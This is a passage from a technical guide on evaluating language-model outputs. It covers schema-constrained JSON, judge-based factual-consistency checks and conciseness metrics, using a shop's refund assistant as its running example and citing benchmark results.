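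|---|---|---|
| Match the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid object | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid object | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The models solved fewer problems under the constraint. But without it, many of their correct answers were in objects that software couldn't use, so the number of usable correct answers hardly changed. The type of failure changed more, because nearly all the outputs that would have failed validation became valid objects with wrong answers.

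The average also obscures differences between models. Two versions of Qwen2.5 lost accuracy. SmolLM2 gained accuracy because it was poor at producing JSON without help. In a separate test, the accuracy of a larger Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

In Ray's most striking result, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 calendar requests into JSON objects, all valid with or without schema enforcement. Enforcing the schema reduced the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 failures under enforcement had a wrong duration, and in 102 of them nothing else was wrong. In one case, the model booked 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A general loss of ability would probably have affected dates and names as well, so this looks like a narrow fault in how one model and one grammar handled a number. The fault would still be serious for anyone running that calendar, and a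 validator would not detect it because every object was valid.

Geng and colleagues found the opposite effect with a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On three reasoning tasks, the model did at least as well with each of four constraint tools as it did without them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%. Guidance scored best on all three tasks, and the project that develops it also hosts the benchmark's code, but the other three tools did not reduce accuracy either.

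Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the schemas. Geng and colleagues had the model fill in a `reasoning` field before `answer`, whereas Ray's main schema made it answer at once. In a smaller study of four models, Ray also tried a schema with room for a rationale, and accuracy rose from 26.8% to 36.5%. Accuracy was 40.7% when the model solved the problem freely and the result was put into JSON afterwards. Ray recommends this last approach, calling it "reason free, constrain late", but the study had only 20 examples per type of task for each model, too few to establish which design is best.

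The order of keys matters for the same reason. OpenAI's models and Google's models since Gemini 2.5 write keys in the order of the schema, while Anthropic's models write required keys first. The shop's schema begins with `answer`, so the assistant writes its promise to the customer before it names a policy page or decides on the refund. It would be easy to test a schema that begins with `source_ids`, followed by a new key for a short explanation. Anthropic advises asking for a brief explanation rather than step-by-step reasoning, because asking for the model's reasoning can trigger a refusal.

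There is only weak evidence that enforcing a schema harms the output of large current models. In the three that Singh and colleagues tested, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. A company with a large model and a simple schema should usually turn enforcement on. One with a very small model should first compare results with and without enforcement on its own requests.

### Measures to keep after turning enforcement on

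Suppose the shop compares both settings on the same 10,000 requests and has people check the values:

| Outputs | Prompt only | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the format check | 500 | 50 |
| Pass, with every value right | 9,200 | 9,250 |
| Pass, with a wrong value | 300 | 700 |

The first-attempt pass rate rises from 95.0% to 99.5%, and slightly more customers get a correct reply. But wrong values in valid objects, which the pass rate doesn't measure, more than double, from 3% to 7% of requests. The shop can usually retry after a format failure, while a wrong `refund_due` can cost it the price of the headphones.

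Ray therefore recommends tracking the rate of wrong answers in valid objects separately. The shop should calculate it by dividing the number of these answers by the number of all requests, as in the table.

The first-attempt pass rate is still worth tracking. It should now stay close to 100%, so even a small fall is worth investigating. The log needs a new category for schemas that the provider rejected, and the shop still needs its full validator to check the length limits and linked values that the provider doesn't enforce.

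Code can also catch some wrong values. It can compare `refund_due` with the delivery date in the order record and hold any refund outside the 30 days. It can track how often each value occurs, too. A sudden rise in 180-minute meetings would have exposed the calendar fault without a judge model. A jump in the share of `refund_due: true` on the day of a schema change would be just as suspicious.

These checks would still miss the wrong refund for the headphones, which arrived three weeks ago and are within the 30 days. The order record doesn't show that the customer opened them. Detecting the error requires both her message and the returns page, so the monitor has to compare the text of the reply with its source.

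## Factual consistency: checking each claim against the source

The reply about the headphones promises a refund that the returns page rules out, so it is not factually consistent. An output is factually consistent when the source supports what it says. Here the source is the returns page together with the customer's own message. Factual consistency is also commonly called faithfulness or groundedness. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the home page of LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark for such checks, calls it grounded factuality.

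### Consistent, correct and relevant

A reply can be consistent with its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier describe a detector they built at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The detector takes the source as true, and they treat checking the source as a separate problem. The word "hallucination" is used both for departures from the source and for factual errors. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, calls the first faithfulness hallucination and the second, which contradicts established facts, factual hallucination. A team that buys a "hallucination score" should find out which of these it measures.

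Relevance is whether the reply addresses the question. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a toolkit of the same name for scoring answers based on retrieved documents. The toolkit measures relevance separately from factual consistency. A model writes questions that the answer would fit, and code calculates how similar they are to the real question. The false promise of a refund would score well on relevance because the customer asked about a refund.

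The three properties can come apart in replies to the same customer:

| Reply | Situation | Consistent | Correct | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can get store credit." | The returns page is up to date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "You can get store credit." | The shop ended store credit last week and forgot to change the page | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You can get a full refund." | The page is up to date | No | No | Yes |
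| "The headphones have a two-year warranty." | True, but the page doesn't mention warranties | No | Yes | No |

Judges also have trouble distinguishing whether a source is relevant from whether it supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of writing a function as a sum, has finitely many terms. The cited page is on topic but defines the series as infinite. The paper's six judges disagreed on 378 decisions, 263 about relevance and 115 about support. The disagreements about relevance were mostly over sources that were on topic but didn't match the facts. A rubric for factual consistency should therefore state that being on topic is not enough for a source to support a claim.

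### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant mentions the two-year warranty, which is real but appears nowhere in the source. Most benchmarks count such a claim as unsupported. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), for which people marked errors word by word in nearly 18,000 answers from six models, does so because models often get details wrong when they rely on memory, so applications usually tell them to keep to the documents. It also gives unsupported claims that may be true an extra label, so that others can leave them out. Similarly, Datadog's detector lets customers flag only contradictions and ignore unsupported claims. The shop should flag both, because an invented policy can cost it as much as a misquoted one, but record them under different labels.

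A reply that accurately repeats an error in its source is still consistent with that source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, makes this point about answers based on incorrect retrieved text. If the returns page is out of date, the judge should pass a reply that matches it, and someone should correct the page. Sources can also contradict themselves. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies against Wikipedia in *FActScore* and found a page whose table listed one award for a film while its text mentioned several. The judge has no basis for choosing between two such passages, so its rubric should let it report a conflict.

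A fair inference counts as supported even if no sentence in the source states it. "You are within 30 days" follows from the 30-day limit on the page and the three weeks in the customer's message. The judge needs both the page and the message to confirm this. A good test is whether the claim must be true if the source is. "Your credit will arrive today" fails this test, however plausible it sounds. Niu and colleagues classify such additions as "subtle introduction of baseless information".

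A paraphrase is consistent if it keeps the meaning, so "money back" can stand for "refund". Numbers are harder to judge. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), the judge Llama 3.3 often marked claims false for any rounding until its prompt allowed small differences. "About 30 hours of battery life" is a harmless version of 29.5 hours, but "about a month" is a poor version of a 30-day deadline. Because whether rounding is acceptable depends on the use, the rubric has to state which numbers must match exactly.

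The check also needs a rule for empty fields. Niu and colleagues noticed that models often treat a null as "no", and they counted the resulting claims as unsupported. If `water_resistant` is null in the shop's product data, the assistant has no basis for telling a customer that the headphones aren't water-resistant.

The most deceptive case is a reply that claims the source has no answer when it does. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) opens with an example from RAGTruth. Someone wanted to know what people usually pay to build another storey onto a home. The assistant had retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge model given only the reply found no error in three separate runs, but it flagged the reply when it was also given the passages.

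"The passages don't give the cost" is a claim about the source, so a judge can check it like any other claim. It can also detect that "our policy doesn't cover opened headphones" contradicts the returns page. A bare "I can't help with that" makes no claim about the source, so detecting when such refusals are wrong requires a separate check.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

An answer often mixes supported and unsupported statements. Min and colleagues found both in 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote in biographies in 2023. They therefore broke each biography into what they called atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. Es and colleagues applied the same idea to the passages that an application retrieves for a question. The procedure has four steps:

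1. Split the answer into claims. Each should contain one piece of information and make sense on its own, so "they" becomes "the headphones".
2. For each claim, find the passage in the source that bears on it.
3. Decide whether that passage supports the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

If *S* is the set of claims and *V* the set of supported ones, the score is

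$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Suppose another customer bought the same headphones, also received them three weeks ago, and has not opened them. The assistant replies: "Yes, we refund unopened goods. You have 30 days from delivery, and your headphones arrived three weeks ago, so you are still in time. You will get $249 back."

| Claim | Passage that bears on it | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| The shop refunds unopened goods | The returns page | Yes |
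| The limit is 30 days from delivery | The returns page | Yes |
| The headphones arrived three weeks ago | The customer's message | Yes |
| The customer is still in time | The page and the message together | Yes |
| The refund will be $249 | None | No |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. The assistant invented the amount, since neither the page nor the message contains a price. If the shop also gave the model the order record, the record would be part of the source and the judge could check the amount against it.

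The score also depends on how finely the model splits the answer. If the model keeps "you can return the headphones for a full refund" as one claim, the original reply to the first customer contains two claims and scores 0.5. If the model splits it into "you can return the headphones" and "you will get a full refund", the reply scores 0.67, even though it makes the same false promise. Changing the splitting prompt can therefore change the average score on a dashboard while the replies stay the same.

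An answer may also contain no claims, in which case the formula divides by zero. Min and colleagues leave out answers in which the model declines to respond. The shop should do the same and count them as refusals, because a default score of 1 would make an assistant that refuses everything look perfect.

Early tests of the method were encouraging but easy. Es and colleagues used 50 Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT answer a question about each one, once with the text and once without. Their score matched human judgments of which answer was more faithful in 95% of the pairs, while a single rating from 0 to 10 by ChatGPT matched them in 72%. They broke ties between ratings at random, which must have lowered the simple rating's result somewhat. Telling an answer based on the page from one written without it is also much easier than finding one wrong amount in an otherwise good reply.

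### What an average hides

The reply gets a fairly high score, 0.8, even though it gives the customer the wrong amount, the one figure she is likely to remember. The formula gives every claim the same weight, so a reply with the right amount but a wrong delivery date would also score 0.8. Min and colleagues list this equal weighting among their assumptions, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, keeps it.

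Averaging over many replies hides even more. Suppose the shop has 1,000 replies with five claims each, and 100 of them contain an invented amount. The average score is

$$\frac{900 \times 1.0 + 100 \times 0.8}{1000} = 0.98$$

A dashboard would show 98% while one customer in ten received a false figure. Long answers make the gap wider. If each claim has a probability *q* of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

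$$1-(1-q)^n$$

When *q* is 2%, this is about 10% for five claims and 51% for 35, roughly the number of facts in one of ChatGPT's biographies. The average score is 0.98 in both cases.

Min and colleagues used an average because they wanted to compare models, and an all-or-nothing rule would give zero both to a biography with two thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth right. The shop has a different purpose, so it should report the share of replies with at least one unsupported claim and, separately, the share in which an unsupported claim concerns money, a deadline or a customer's rights. The average is still useful for noticing gradual changes.

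A reply can get a perfect score and still be incomplete. "You can return the headphones" scores 1.0 for the first customer but leaves out that she will get only store credit.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Splitting an answer into claims takes extra calls to a model, so many teams ask the judge for one verdict on the whole answer. This works well for short replies, but in longer ones the judge can miss a single wrong detail among correct statements.

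*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) compares the two approaches by adding more and more factual errors to answers and recording how the scores fall. Scores from judges that rated the whole answer tracked the number of errors less closely than scores from methods that split the answer up. The judges compared the answers with a reference answer, though, which differs somewhat from checking a reply against its source.

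*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) provides evidence on detecting single wrong details. The system breaks a claim into parts, has models from different providers check each part, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson ran it on the test portion of LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. In one dataset, which pairs long news articles with summaries of several sentences, the system flagged 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. One of its component models flagged 21 when it read each summary whole. Of the 15 items that only the full system got right, eight depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time.

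The closer reading led to more false alarms. On average over the 11 datasets, the system flagged 77% of the unsupported claims, compared with 67% for the component model, but it passed only 82% of the supported ones, compared with 89%. The gap in supported claims passed was largest on statements from Wikipedia, at 71% for the system and 88% for the component model. In a sample of errors from that dataset, the system's mistakes mostly came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or withholding approval over a trivial missing detail. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system. It combines splitting with a panel of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

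In Datadog's detector, the judge lists every point on which the answer and the source may disagree, and must quote both texts for each one. It then labels the point a contradiction or an unsupported claim, or withdraws it if the quotes agree. The judge does this in free text, a smaller model puts the list into a fixed format, and ordinary code derives the verdict. The prompt also presents the source as "expert advice" and the reply as a "candidate answer", to make clear which one the judge should trust.

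Biswas and Vernier compared this with a prompt from Patronus AI, another company that makes evaluation tools, using GPT-4o as the judge both times. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and F1 is a combined score that is high only if precision and sensitivity both are:

| Prompt | RAGTruth precision | RAGTruth sensitivity | RAGTruth F1 | HaluBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog, two steps | 78.8% | 83.3% | 0.810 | 0.844 |
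| Patronus AI | 90.5% | 68.1% | 0.777 | 0.862 |

Datadog's prompt found more of the bad answers in RAGTruth but raised more false alarms. It did slightly worse on HaluBench, where a model had produced the bad answers by altering good ones. The RAGTruth results are more informative for a monitor because the errors in that dataset arose naturally. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the trade-off between the prompts matters more than the exact scores.

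### Entailment models and repeated samples

A small entailment model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, can serve as the judge instead of a large language model. Given a passage and a claim, it returns the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It uses little enough compute to run on every reply. *Can We Trust the Judges?* recommends using a language model to split the answer and an entailment model to check the pieces.

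Kumar and colleagues linked the verdicts of an entailment model into a graph of claims and source sentences, and identified errors by patterns in the graph. On 390 answers from RAGTruth, this method found 92.7% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 91.5% for a language model that also had the source. It raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, and the language model raised 7.5. Without the graph, the same entailment model found only 64% of the errors when it compared claims and passages pair by pair.

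The method failed on summaries. It flagged 96% of the bad ones but also 92% of the good ones, because it treated paraphrases as unsupported. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.522, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It scored 0.621 on LLM-AggreFact, well below the 0.750 published for MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check claims against documents. An entailment model could be enough to check an assistant that quotes its policy pages closely, but checking one that explains them in its own words requires a trained checker like MiniCheck or a language model.

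SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, works without any source. It asks the model the same question again, 20 times in their experiments, and checks whether the new answers support each sentence of the original one. The idea is that a model repeats what it knows, while its inventions vary. If *x*ₙ is 0 when answer *n* supports the sentence and 1 when it doesn't, the inconsistency score is

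$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n$$

This approach detected false sentences better than the model's own word probabilities did in a test on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote from memory about people and other subjects. But it measures how stable an answer is, and a model can make the same mistake every time. If the assistant misreads the returns page and promises a refund in 19 of 20 new replies, the false promise gets an inconsistency score of only 0.05.

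Biswas and Vernier estimate that repeated sampling also often raises costs five- to tenfold. In Cherif's test on 600 answers from small models, comparing five samples gave a hallucinated answer a higher score than a correct one about 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The method makes most sense for applications where the model answers without a source text, so the shop should use its policy page instead.

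### How many unsupported claims current judges miss

Unsupported claims are still common in the output of current models. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard for summarising documents, on which the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%.

Judges have improved slowly on LLM-AggreFact. In November 2026, the best published balanced accuracy was 79.5%, and the top five systems were within one percentage point of each other. All five were decision models, a new type that returns a choice and a probability without writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.51%, too close to that best score to count as better.

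Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can let through very different numbers of errors. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave 495 claims from the benchmark to a decision model called Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims it passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
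| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

Only 198 of the claims were unsupported, and the difference between the judges comes from Jev missing 46 of them and low-effort Astra missing 28. The prompt also told Astra to leave reasoning out of its reply, and at low effort it usually did no hidden reasoning either. It might do better with a prompt that encourages reasoning. At these prices, the shop could have Jev check every reply and send those where a mistake would be expensive, such as promises of money, to the stronger judge.

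The way a benchmark averages its results affects how good a judge looks. Hobbs and Hinson report that one of their component models flagged 67% of unsupported claims, with each of the 11 datasets weighted equally. Weighting every claim equally instead would raise that figure to about 74%. The same model's rate ranged from 37% on the long news summaries to 84% on a set of fact-checking claims, so the shop can't determine from any overall figure how many false promises its judge would miss.

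Unsupported claims were rare in the RAGTruth part of the test. The same model flagged about 1,000 of the 1,269 unsupported claims there, but it also flagged about 1,100 of the 15,102 supported ones, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

Claims are harder to check against longer documents. The model's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% on documents of under 200 words to 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,913 Japanese claims about misleading information on social media. They also found lower scores when models had to locate the relevant content in longer or multiple sources.

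Some of the remaining errors are probably disagreements about what counts as support. Two people who independently marked answers for RAGTruth agreed on whether an answer contained an error in 91.8% of cases, but agreed on only 78.8% of the marked passages. A judge can't be expected to match labels that people disagree on. The scores may also be too high, because the labels have been public for years and models may have seen them in training.

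### What the judge needs to see

All these results are for judges that receive the source. To measure the effect of withholding it, Kumar and colleagues gave the same judges the same outputs with and without the source, on datasets covering question answering, summaries, translation and other tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact with and without the source document. Without it, their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587, slightly better than guessing. With it, their balanced accuracy was 0.775 to 0.795. Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as the share of supported claims wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. Using a more expensive judge made very little difference by comparison, though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

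A good example answer is a poor substitute for the source on open-ended tasks. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in summaries of news articles and varied what else it received:

| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| A correct summary by a person | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article and the correct summary | 0.618 | 70% |

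A good summary leaves out many true details, and the judge apparently flagged any sentence that was missing from the example summary. On questions with one right answer, the judge did better with an example answer than with the source, with a balanced accuracy of 0.919 compared to 0.852. The shop could therefore give its judge a stored answer to "How many days do I have?", but an example reply to a complicated complaint might make the judge less accurate.

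The judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer when it had no source, 7.5 when it had the right passages, and 20.9 when it had the passages for a different question. The shop's judge should therefore read the page stored in the log, not the result of a new search.

On 166 answers, the judge found almost as many of the marked errors with only the three source sentences closest to each claim (90.8%) as with the full source (92.7%). The selected sentences made up 11% of the source text. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each error the judge reported lowered false alarms to 2.88, and the judge found almost as many errors as before. In a separate test on summaries of long documents, the judge became less accurate when it had to restate the source first.

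The 98% is less certain than the results on LLM-AggreFact, where the researchers could compare each verdict directly with a human label. In the RAGTruth tests, the judge wrote its complaints in free text, and a small language model decided whether each one referred to a marked error. No person checked these decisions. When the researchers instead matched complaints to errors by the quoted words, a judge without the source found 95% of the errors and a judge with the source found 92%, because the judge without the source quoted so much of the text.

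Having the source didn't always help. On translations from English into German and Russian, the judge found 7 and 11 percentage points fewer errors, respectively, when it could see the original. On summaries of long documents, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions with numerical thresholds before the relevant runs and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met their thresholds, and 50 went in the predicted direction. Their theory treats a judge as a control device like a thermostat, and most of its quantitative predictions failed. One that held was that giving the judge the source would help it a lot on LLM-AggreFact. They kept the records of the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when the predictions were made.

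The assistant depends on the right source as much as its judge does. In a further test, two models answered 32% and 45% of questions correctly from memory and 93% and 95% when given the right material, but only 20% when given material for another question. If many replies from the shop's assistant fail the consistency check, it is worth checking whether the search is finding the right policy pages.

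### Revising on a judge's feedback

Some applications send the judge's complaints back to the model and ask it to revise the reply. Kumar and colleagues tested this on writing instructions, factual questions and school mathematics problems, with automatic scoring that didn't involve the judge. These are the shares that were right after one revision:

| Feedback | Writing instructions followed | Questions | Mathematics |
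|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the needed material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| None, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| An automatic report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Feedback from a judge that lacked the material made the outputs worse on the first two tasks, while the drop on mathematics could be due to chance. On writing instructions, the feedback led the models to fix 90 mistakes but introduce 331 new ones. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the share of instructions followed fell from 85% to 68%.

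The judge in that test saw neither the user's request nor the instructions, an unusually severe handicap. In a follow-up, it saw the request but not the specific requirements, and the share still fell by eight points. On factual questions, its feedback did about as much harm as a bare request to revise. When the judge had the material, its feedback helped only modestly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it improved results on all three tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

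If the shop lets its assistant revise flagged replies, the judge must have the returns page and the customer's message. Otherwise the judge may flag a correct offer of store credit, and the assistant may replace the offer with a refund. The shop should also check the revised reply against the page before sending it, because revision can introduce new errors.

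## Conciseness: telling a short answer from an incomplete one

A reply can agree with the returns page in every claim and still take a customer a minute to read when one sentence would have been enough. Padding can also inflate the consistency score. If the reply with the invented $249 refund repeats its four supported claims, then unless the judge removes duplicates, 8 of its 9 claims count as supported and the score rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

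An answer is concise if nothing can be removed from it without losing content the reader needs. This is different from being short, which code can check with a word count.

### Short, concise and complete

The customer with the unopened headphones asks whether she can return them, and the assistant replies, "Yes, for a full refund." The reply is concise because nothing can be cut from it. But it omits that she has only nine days left to return them, so she will lose the refund if she waits two weeks. A monitor therefore has to check completeness as well as conciseness.

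Suppose the law requires every message about returns to include an 80-word notice of the customer's rights. A reply of 110 words that includes the notice can be concise. A judge model without information about the law would probably classify most of the reply as unnecessary.

How much detail an answer needs also depends on the reader. "Pair them in your phone's Bluetooth settings" is enough for most customers. A customer who writes that she has never owned wireless headphones also needs to know where those settings are and which button to hold down. The judge can't distinguish these cases without the customer's message.

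An answer can also be both too long and incomplete. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about chip-design languages with the accepted answers. It reports that 69.1% of the models' answers were verbose, compared with 5.8% of the accepted ones, and that 49.0% of the models' answers did not fully cover the accepted answer. If both percentages for the models refer to the same set of answers, at least 18% were both verbose and incomplete. A length limit would shorten those answers without adding the missing content.

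### Excess length over a minimal answer

One way to measure conciseness is to write the shortest adequate answer in advance and count how far the model exceeds it. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench on this idea. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. If that answer has *B* characters and the model's has *L*, then

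$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The answer "George Orwell wrote the novel 1984." has 35, so its YapScore is 22.

The benchmark has 304 prompts for which a short answer is best. They include 60 unclear or nearly empty messages, where the model should usually ask what the user wants, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. Borisov and colleagues took each model's median excess in each group and averaged the three medians. These are seven of the 76 models:

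| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

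The oldest model in the table had the lowest average of all 76, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21. The ranking is dated because the companies have replaced most of these models. The differences between kinds of request are more useful to the shop. GPT-5 added almost nothing to factual answers but 272.5 characters to replies to unclear messages, so the shop should track excess length separately for each kind of request.

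YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the assumption that its questions are too easy for that to matter. The formula also gives 0, a perfect score, to any answer shorter than the minimal one, even a blank reply. In the shop's case, a bare "Yes" would score as well as a reply that gave the deadline.

Someone also has to write every minimal answer by hand. The shop could do this for its 50 most common questions, but not for everything customers ask.

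### Compression by a second model

Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, avoid the need for a prepared answer by having a model shorten the one it is given. The model writes three versions: a summary in new words, an extract of the most relevant sentences, and the original text with every non-essential word deleted. The score is the average length of the three as a share of the original:

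$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|AS|}{|A|} + \frac{|ES|}{|A|} + \frac{|RW|}{|A|}\right)$$

Here |*A*| is the number of words in the answer, and |*AS*|, |*ES*| and |*RW*| are the numbers of words in the summary, the extract and the pruned text. Suppose a 100-word reply shrinks to 60, 50 and 70 words:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{60}{100} + \frac{50}{100} + \frac{70}{100}\right) = 0.60$$

A score of 1 means that the model could not shorten the answer at all.

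The paper prints each term in a longer form, 1 − (|*A*| − |*AS*|)/|*A*|, which simplifies to the one above. But it describes |*AS*|, |*ES*| and |*RW*| as the differences in length between the answer and the shortened texts. In the example those differences are 40, 50 and 30, which would give a score of 0.40. An answer that couldn't be shortened would get 0, the worst possible score. The formula makes sense only if the symbols stand for the lengths of the shortened texts. The paper also sets the value to zero when a rewrite meant to be shorter is longer than the original. If the value is a length, zero would mean that the answer had been shortened to nothing, so a team that implements the metric should use the original length instead.

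With a second prompt, a model checks whether each version keeps the meaning and all names, dates and places. The published formula doesn't use the result, so if the summary drops the 30-day deadline, the reply still loses points for including it. The shop should discard versions that fail this check.

Even then, the model may cut the legal notice or the beginner's instructions. Ghafari and colleagues give financial disclosures and explanations for learners as examples of necessary text that looks redundant. Borisov and colleagues object that the method measures an answer only against itself. "Yes, for a full refund" would score close to 1 because hardly anything can be removed, even though it leaves out the deadline.

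### Asking a judge for a score

The simplest method is to ask a judge model how concise an answer is. Ghafari and colleagues compared this with their metric on WikiEval, a set of questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o rewrote each answer with filler and repetition but no new facts, and three people rated the answers for conciseness from 1 to 5.

ConCISE scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.63 with the human ratings, depending on which model did the shortening. (A rank correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) When a judge model was simply asked to score conciseness from 0 to 10, the correlation was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the task was to pick the more concise of two answers, ConCISE matched people's choices 90% to 94% of the time. A judge asked directly matched them 39% of the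 time, below the 50% expected by chance.

This test is small, and it is easy for a metric based on length because the padded answers were much longer by design. A plain word count might have done nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. Real replies are harder to judge because their extra sentences often contain useful information, such as a caveat that only some customers need. The judge that scored from 0 to 10 also received the answer without the question, while the human raters saw both. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The test is good evidence against that judge's prompt, but weak evidence that a current judge with a careful rubric would fail.

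A careful rubric would list what an answer can omit and what it must keep. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that does this in its instructions to the models that write and check the answers. The models may cut preambles and filler, but never doses, time windows or warning signs. After this change, the average answer fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Before it, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out required points, while those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68.

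The shop's rubric could list the details an answer must keep, which are the amount, the form of the refund, the deadline and any legal notice. The judge could return "too long" with the sentences to cut, or "incomplete" with the missing item, instead of a number.

A judge's verdict on whether an answer left out something the user requested deserves less trust than its verdict on whether the answer broke off early. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on 96 answers with a blind reading of the same answers. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.97 for whether an answer broke off early but only 0.26 for omissions, which the judge reported too often.

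DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar weakness in judge models that assess medical answers. Across three judges and several rubrics, a judge would rank a complete answer above an incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding worked examples made the judges flag many more answers as incomplete but did not make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases.

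The shop's judge has an easier task, because it can compare the reply with a returns page and a short list of required items. Code can also help with the most serious omissions, for example by checking that every reply about a refund contains a date or a number of days.

### Do judges favour long answers?

Some judges reward length for its own sake, which researchers call verbosity bias. If a team tunes its prompts to raise its scores from such a judge, it will end up with longer replies. Borisov and colleagues summarise studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality. On trivial arithmetic questions, it even preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

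Judge models' preference for longer answers may be partly reasonable. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, attribute part of it to the amount of information in an answer, which tends to grow with length. People also prefer longer answers in some settings. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the measured preference for longer responses was 12.9% for people and 17.3% for judge models.

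Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no verbosity bias in newer judges. They gave 21 judges pairs of answers to MT-Bench's open-ended questions. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that the problem has shrunk substantially since 2023, but caution that they used only one pairwise rubric and one way of measuring the bias.

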